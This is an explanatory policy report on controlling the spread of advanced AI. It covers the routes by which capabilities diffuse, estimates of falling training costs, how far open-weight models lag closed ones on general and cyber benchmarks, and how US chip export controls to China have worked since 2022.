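# Controlling the Spread of Advanced AI and the Risks of Concentrating It

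## What controlling the spread of AI would mean

Nonproliferation, a term AI policy has borrowed from nuclear arms control, means limiting how many states, companies, criminal groups or individuals can obtain a powerful capability. The policies include export controls (rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain places or people), licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on publishing models for anyone to download. Most of these policies target frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because people might misuse them, for instance to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon.

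The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), under the heading "Nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce and leads to single points of failure." They consider enforcement infeasible because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price for everyone else. Malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. To keep working, the restrictions would have to become steadily harsher and would need unprecedented international coordination.

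The other claim concerns single points of failure, parts whose failure brings down everything that depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase for two dangers. The first is in the barrier itself, because a society that relies on keeping a model from dangerous people is badly placed if the model leaks. The second is in the market that restriction produces. If many applications run on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every application that runs on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. Both dangers can exist even if AI is powerful and important. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and still want policy to centre on resilience, a society's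 capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover.

The opposing view is that if a capability can cause mass harm, a few holders are easier to watch than many, and one malicious holder among many may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore want states to keep AI chips and weaponisable models away from terrorists and small pariah states, while the great powers deter one another. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments could monitor a handful of holders, but doubt that the number would stay that small.

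### What there is to control

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far off the outputs are and adjusts the numbers slightly. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) lists four inputs to AI development: compute (the computing power used to train or run a model), data, algorithmic insights and talent. The last two are loosely called know-how. Some of it is in papers and published code, and some is only in the experience of engineers who have dealt with faults in large training runs before.

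Governments can control chips much more easily than algorithms, data or model weights. Chips have to be shipped from one address to another, and a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for export controls on the fact that chips are physical, unlike algorithms and data. Trained model weights aren't physical either. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and warns that a state might never be able to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model.

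Training a frontier model also takes far more chips than running a copy of it. According to Barnett, training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing), but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A limit on chips can therefore prevent an actor from training a frontier model yet do almost nothing to prevent that actor from running one trained by someone else. It can do more to restrict heavy use, because running more copies takes more chips.

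Most users never handle a model's weights. They use a closed model as a hosted service, sending text to the developer, which keeps the weights, runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model. It has none of these powers over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, states that developers lose control once they publish the weights. However, hosting lets the provider see what users type, and it can exclude people through price or eligibility rules, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, whereas people who hold the weights can audit the model and adapt it to their own needs.

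The power to withdraw a hosted model is far-reaching but can be crude. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it pulled both models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). The department later reversed its ban on Fable 5. An order of this kind could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded to their own machines.

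### How a capability spreads

An actor that lacks a capability can come by it in six main ways.

- Buying or renting compute. With enough chips, whether bought openly, smuggled or rented from a cloud provider, an actor can train a model of its own or run one whose weights it has.
- Independent rediscovery. Other developers reach the same ability through their own research, usually with help from whatever the field has published. Cottier distinguishes replication (training the same design again from scratch), incremental research (a small change to an existing method, with a comparable or better result) and multiple discovery (two groups arriving separately at the same idea).
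- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The copier needs only hosted access, perhaps through a reseller, and never sees the original weights.
- Open release. A developer publishes its weights. It need not be the developer that a government is trying to restrain; a rival or a foreign company will do.
- Theft. An intruder or an insider copies the weights, or the research secrets behind them.
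- Movement of people and ideas. Engineers change employers and countries, and methods travel with them. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading US labs at up to 70 percent, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that the migration of experts can make export controls largely ineffective over time.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists controls for several of these routes: securing weights and algorithmic secrets, restricting access to a limited set of users, and limiting open release. It also lists two controls that depend on further research. One is making models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked file would be of little use to a thief who lacked that hardware. The other is making models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous purposes.

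Some routes have mattered more than others. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced nine models similar to GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. Until May 2022, developers mostly got such a model through incremental research. Then Meta let approved researchers download its equivalent, OPT-175B, and open publication became the main route. A shortage of compute held developers back most, followed by a shortage of expertise, while data and ideas were hardly an obstacle. Leaks and espionage seemed to have played no part. But Cottier also found that even Google and DeepMind had been slow to see how useful these models were, so the apparent absence of theft in those years is weak evidence of how likely theft is once a model's value is well known.

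Because the routes run side by side, closing one of them may achieve less than it appears to. Commey treats each route as delivering the capability at a random moment, with a constant chance per year. The actor takes whichever route delivers first, so the rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, and the average wait is 1/λ.

Suppose an actor has three routes to advanced AI, and each alone would take two years on average, a rate of 0.5 a year. Together they give a rate of 1.5 a year and an average wait of eight months. Closing one route completely lengthens the wait to twelve months, and closing a second lengthens it to twenty-four. The second closure adds three times as much delay as the first, so the value of any control depends heavily on how well the other routes are controlled. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. A published breakthrough that made training much cheaper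 would break that assumption by speeding up several routes at once.

Some routes also depend on each other, which makes control easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers groups that want to use AI to do research that an international agreement forbids. They would probably need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. In that case, they could not start until they had both, and reliably keeping either one from them would be enough to stop them.

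The spread of AI here means the spread of a capability, which can happen without the spread of the particular model that first had it. Commey asks when an actor can use an "adequate substitute" for a stated purpose. A substitute may be good enough for finding flaws in software but not for conducting a whole intrusion, so a model's capability can have spread for one purpose and not for another.

### Four meanings of "feasible"

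People who argue over whether nonproliferation is feasible often have different aims in mind. The most ambitious aim is to keep a capability permanently within an approved circle. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, explains why this is so hard in AI by distinguishing the frontier from any fixed level of capability. Building the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so few actors can do it. But once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing it falls steeply. Chip controls might therefore limit who can assemble a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are useless against a person with eight GPUs in a basement, and a fixed ability such as helping a novice engineer smallpox will eventually come within that person's reach.

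Delay is a more modest aim. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and a follower or open-weight model reaching it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities, a figure cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Defences can catch up in the time between a capability first appearing and its becoming widely available, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer" and which is more commonly called the adaptation window. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they think restriction can gain a few months at most.

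A control can also succeed by making a capability more expensive, even if actors can still get it. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) models actors who weigh a capability's value to them against the cost of getting it. A higher cost deters only actors for whom the capability was barely worth getting. An intelligence service willing to pay ten times the price would still get it.

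The last meaning is selective exclusion, which keeps out criminals and small groups but not large states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this kind of nonproliferation. The first of the two claims in *AI as Normal Technology* is weakest here, because a wealthy state can easily pay for a training run and a gang cannot. Cottier was 85 percent confident that for two years after GPT-3, only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, had publicly produced a comparable model. This protection ends once someone publishes weights of the same quality, because the gang then no longer needs to train a model. It is fair to call permanently excluding everyone "infeasible", but the word is much too strong for keeping out poorly funded groups for a limited time.

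### Four questions for every control

Assessing a control means asking how long it delays the spread of a given capability, whom it keeps out, what burdens it imposes, and what happens when it fails.

The delay from a control is easy to overstate. Followers would trail the leaders even without any policy, because frontier training is expensive and companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so only the extra delay should be attributed to the control. That extra delay can also shrink while the rules stay the same. In Sytsma's model, falling costs keep increasing the number of actors who find the capability worth acquiring, until the authorities may be unable to sustain the enforcement required.

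Restricting an AI capability delays defenders as well as attackers, so its effect depends on how long each group waits. Commey shows that under restriction, sophisticated attackers have a capability for longer than ordinary defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. A state agency can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman, while the security staff of a small hospital will probably do none of these. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, but nobody has measured these delays. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so restriction delays them longest. A restriction that works well against amateurs can therefore still leave the hospital worse off against professionals.

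Controls on the spread of AI largely burden people who pose no threat. In June 2026 they affected every customer of two Anthropic models, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the episode to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that gated releases and export controls may also concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers outside the leading companies also lose the deep access to models that safety work requires.

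A leaked model is harder to contain than a smuggled shipment of chips. The shipment adds a limited number of chips, and officials who discover it can tighten the rules for the next one, but a single leaked file can supply everyone who wants it, and no later rule will bring it back. How much harm follows depends on what else an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, Kapoor and Narayanan name materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Sytsma expects such inputs to remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are.

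## How fast a capability becomes cheap and widely available

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper also gives an example closer to today's systems. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Falling costs like these work against any control on who can build a model. How long a control delays an excluded actor depends on how fast costs fall and how much money that actor has.

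### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

As chips improve, a dollar buys more calculations. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years for machine-learning processors, or about 1.4 times a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 1.3 times a year.

Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed for a given result. The best-known case is the move from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. A new algorithm also takes effect sooner than a new chip, because a developer can use it in the next training run.

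Better data has a similar effect. Developers used to train mostly on raw web pages, but they now filter the text heavily and add synthetic (machine-written) text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Anson Ho finds it plausible that most of what researchers call "algorithmic progress" comes from data, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and its databases provide much of the evidence on how fast AI spreads.

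### Estimates of the rate

The most common estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls threefold each year, counting improvements in algorithms and data but not cheaper chips. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Newer estimates are mostly higher, and very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure how much capability extra compute adds on its own, they then compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. The comparison within families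 is the weakest step because its results vary by family. The first two generations of Llama imply a four- or fivefold fall a year, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Ho's best guess in the February essay is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Unlike most earlier studies, his estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into one that reasons or follows instructions. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. The paper tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability, so it better describes progress among developers who are catching up than among those in the lead. The *International AI Safety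 Report 2026* cites a lower estimate, from a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year.

The estimates vary this much mainly because the data are poor. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have to fit trend lines to a few data points. Ho mentions one such line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement a year. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

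The price of running a model also falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about threefold of that to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the algorithmic part at 3.22-fold on a test of graduate-level science, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but cautions that the estimate comes from a small set of open models over a short period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), with data up to October 2026, finds that the price of a fixed quality of service falls 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. Almost all of that decline comes from new models that offer more ability per dollar. Sellers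 keep the prices of existing models roughly the same, so the decline doesn't show up in any single model's list price.

These averages may greatly overstate how fast costs fall for developers who can afford only small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gains come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In its experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one thirty times larger. Of the roughly 7,000-fold gain that the study accounts for between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at every size. However, the study extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out better data, which small developers can also use. Costs probably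 fall more slowly for an amateur than for a large company, but nobody knows by how much.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

It is tempting to conclude that falling costs level the field. Pilz and colleagues show why they need not. Suppose a developer invests *i* dollars in training. A function f_h, which stands for the hardware, turns dollars into calculations, and a function f_a, which stands for the algorithms, turns calculations into performance *p*:

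p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance (the performance effect), and this applies to the richest developers as much as to anyone.

In their illustration, three actors have constant budgets: a frontier developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As training becomes more efficient, the frontier developer becomes able to do so, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the frontier developer has moved well beyond X. A capability can therefore become common while only a few actors have the most advanced ones, and well-funded developers will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first.

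A lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Once software reads handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, a bigger budget barely improves it, and followers catch up. Some dangerous abilities may be like this. If a model can already take a novice through every step of making a pathogen, a far better model elsewhere doesn't make the first one safer unless the better model helps with defence. Pilz and colleagues expect that better models will often help defenders in cybersecurity, but they suspect that biotechnology favours the attacker. In direct contests such as financial trading, by contrast, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

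The illustration also understates the leaders' advantage, because it wrongly assumes that budgets stay the same and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. In 2025 it spent over ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023, so others have to rediscover such methods or hire people who know them.

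### How long a given budget has to wait

A simple formula shows what falling costs mean for a particular actor. Suppose a capability costs C to reach today and the cost falls by a factor g each year. After t years it costs C/g^t. An actor with a budget B can afford it once that equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a capability costs $1 billion and g = 3, a company with $500 million waits about 7.6 months until it can afford it, and a group with $10 million waits about 4.2 years.

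The evidence supports a g above 3, because the threefold improvement covers only algorithms and data, not cheaper chips. Multiplying by 1.3 for hardware raises g to about 4. The same adjustment gives about 8 for the sixfold estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues, and 13 for the tenfold guess in the February essay.

| Budget | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 8 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 7.6 months | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
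| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 11 months |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |

A g of 4 is a reasonable cautious choice, and 8 fits the newer work better. Either way, the group with $10 million waits 6.6 times as long as the company with $500 million, since g cancels out of the ratio. Saying that high training costs delay the spread of a capability by "two years" therefore makes little sense without naming the actor, because the same costs may hold back a large company for a few months and a criminal group for several years.

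The formula also implies that a moderate price increase delays access only briefly. If a control doubles the cost of training, every actor waits ln(2)/ln(g) years longer, whatever its budget. That is six months at g = 4 and four months at g = 8. Growing budgets shorten the wait. If the $10 million group doubles its budget every year, it waits 2.2 years at g = 4 instead of 3.3.

These waits may be too long for skilled followers. Epoch AI's database lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 66 septillion training operations (6.6 × 10²⁵). It lists Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, at about an eleventh of that. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. Even if training efficiency improves tenfold a year, closing an elevenfold gap should have taken about 13 months. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one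 pair of models and Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 "speculative". But followers have advantages that the formula leaves out. They know that a result is possible and roughly how the leader achieved it, and they may have trained on answers from the leader's model.

The formula stops applying when someone publishes the weights. At g = 8, a hobbyist with $1,000 would have to wait about 6.6 years to train the billion-dollar model. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The hobbyist only has to wait for a richer developer to train such a model and release it.

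### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the capability lag by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the work by Ho, Denain and colleagues. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones:

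score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they fit the known scores as well as possible. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test. However, the method reduces each model to one number, which hides the fact that some models are much better at coding than at interpreting images.

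In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index (90 percent interval 7 to 11). Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month average lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those refits. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

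For dangerous uses, the lag in the relevant ability is more informative than the lag in general ability. The four-to-seven-month lag in cyber abilities mentioned earlier comes from two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The other was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence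 because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. A model may also stall partway through a simulation because it can't carry out a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities and, overall, to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Two government bodies, each using its own tests, found a lag of about four months for narrower cyber skills. Still, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

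By October 2026 the cyber lag looked somewhat longer. Using a version of its index for cyber tasks, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model, was six to seven months behind closed models. The gap may have widened again. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Or the lag may look longer only because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

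SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a pattern that would explain such swings. A frontier developer makes a breakthrough, such as models that reason before they answer, and pulls ahead. Others work out what it did and close the gap, until the next breakthrough opens it again. If this pattern holds, the average lag is a poor guide to the months just after a breakthrough, when a new and dangerous ability is most likely to have appeared.

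### What the lag hides

The measured lag between closed and open-weight models can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured the months between a closed model first passing each score threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed them in September 2024. The current lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten on those with private ones. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests or let the questions get into the training data. Part of the difference could also come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies,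 where a faulty setup can lower the scores.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. It trailed the American frontier by less than two months on a popular index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used preliminary scores to calculate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) compared that estimate with Kimi K3's results, which came ten weeks later, and presented the comparison as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But none of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published tested cyber abilities, so the results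 provide little evidence about Amodei's estimate.

All these figures are backward-looking, since they measure the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. Someone deciding whether to release or restrict a new model needs to know how long others will take to match it, which will be longer than these figures if the frontier is speeding up. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 projects about nine months for the two fastest Chinese developers and eleven for the overall trend of Chinese models. These projections extrapolate from short trends, so they deserve less confidence than the backward-looking figures.

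The lag also leaves out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from that date would lengthen the lag, but whether to do so depends on what the lag is being used to assess. An internal model can give its developer or the developer's government an advantage over rivals, but a criminal can't misuse it without stealing it or gaining access.

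A country may also match a rival's model in tests but be unable to run its own on the same scale. AISI spent about $85 on a long attack simulation with either of the two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which got less far. At those prices, the cost of running a model will not stop anyone from attempting a single intrusion. But a country with fewer or older chips can run fewer copies at once, and more slowly, even if its best model is just as good.

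The main difficulty in judging nonproliferation is that nobody knows how long the lag would be without controls. Some of the lag comes from developers' own choices. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. The open-weight model scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. No rule or chip shortage prevented OpenAI from releasing the weights of a better model. A four-month lag could therefore mean that controls achieve almost nothing, or that they have lengthened the lag from one month to four.

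## How chip export controls work and what they have changed

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Its stated aims are to keep the American lead in advanced computing and to slow China's development of competing abilities, including military ones. These rules are the largest test so far of whether a government can slow the spread of AI by controlling one of its inputs.

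### Why chips are the easiest input to control

Chips are easy to control because they are physical and because of how companies make them. An AI chip has two main parts. The logic dies are pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that feeds data to the logic dies at high speed. Both sit on a base that connects them with thousands of tiny wires.

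Each part depends on a handful of suppliers. US firms hold 85 percent of the market for chip designs and design software, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that TSMC also does much of the packaging that joins logic to memory. SK Hynix of South Korea supplies most of Nvidia's HBM, followed by Samsung and the American company Micron, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

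A country that loses access to any one of these suppliers can't easily switch to another. It has to build a replacement, which may require machines that the same few countries control.

### The steps of a control

A control begins with a performance threshold. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

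Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the multiplication makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 16,000. The B300, from the newer Blackwell family, does 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 54,000. The rules also use performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by selling many small chips in place of one large one.

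To export a chip above the threshold, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Under a review policy of "presumption of denial", BIS refuses by default, while under "case-by-case review" the applicant has a real chance of approval. The licence requirement can also apply to foreign sellers, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020, the US government applied this rule to factories anywhere in the world that made chips for Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips.

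BIS also looks at the buyer. It keeps an Entity List of companies and people it considers a security concern, and exporters must check for military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes several weaknesses in these checks. A listing covers only the named parts of a company. Huawei could therefore sell its phone business Honor to a Chinese state consortium in 2020, and reportedly transfer some research teams to it, while Honor was left free to deal with American suppliers. Exporters are liable only for what they know about a chip's final use. BIS has also had trouble inspecting buyers inside China.

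The US also controls the means of making chips, since China could otherwise get around the controls on chips by producing its own. It has barred the sale of EUV machines to China, restricted some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and negotiated similar rules with Japan and the Netherlands. In 2023 it extended the controls to Chinese designers that use American design software, and in 2024 to HBM and advanced packaging tools. These controls also have gaps. As of September 2025, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment. New rules also take a long time to write, giving Chinese companies time to stockpile.

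### What the US has allowed since 2022

The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, slowing the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS revised the thresholds to cover both chips, and Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with less processing power but very fast memory.

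Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume sales to get China to restart exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In August BIS approved the H20 on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip.

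On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the far stronger H200. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called it the most powerful AI chip the US had ever approved for China. A rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, moved the H200 and weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the conditions:

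- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each product's performance.
- The total TPP exported to China and Macau must stay below 50 percent of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- The buyer must have procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely.

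A separate 25 percent tariff applied when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

Few H200s went to China at first. On February 24, 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, spoke of "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. American caution does not seem to explain the delay, since Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. China, however, had stopped clearing H200s through customs in January.

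ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, though most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. By then the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several had received about 10,000 chips each.

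Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin generation exceed the January rule's performance limit, so exporters cannot use case-by-case review to sell them to China. A further rule, which took effect on November 19, added licence requirements for five countries through which chips might reach China and for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The controls had loosened and tightened several times in two years, partly in response to trade talks. Estimates of their effect therefore reflect this changing policy, and a steadier one might have achieved more.

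### China's share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more than that, and Google owned about a quarter of the total. China's share had fallen over time. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

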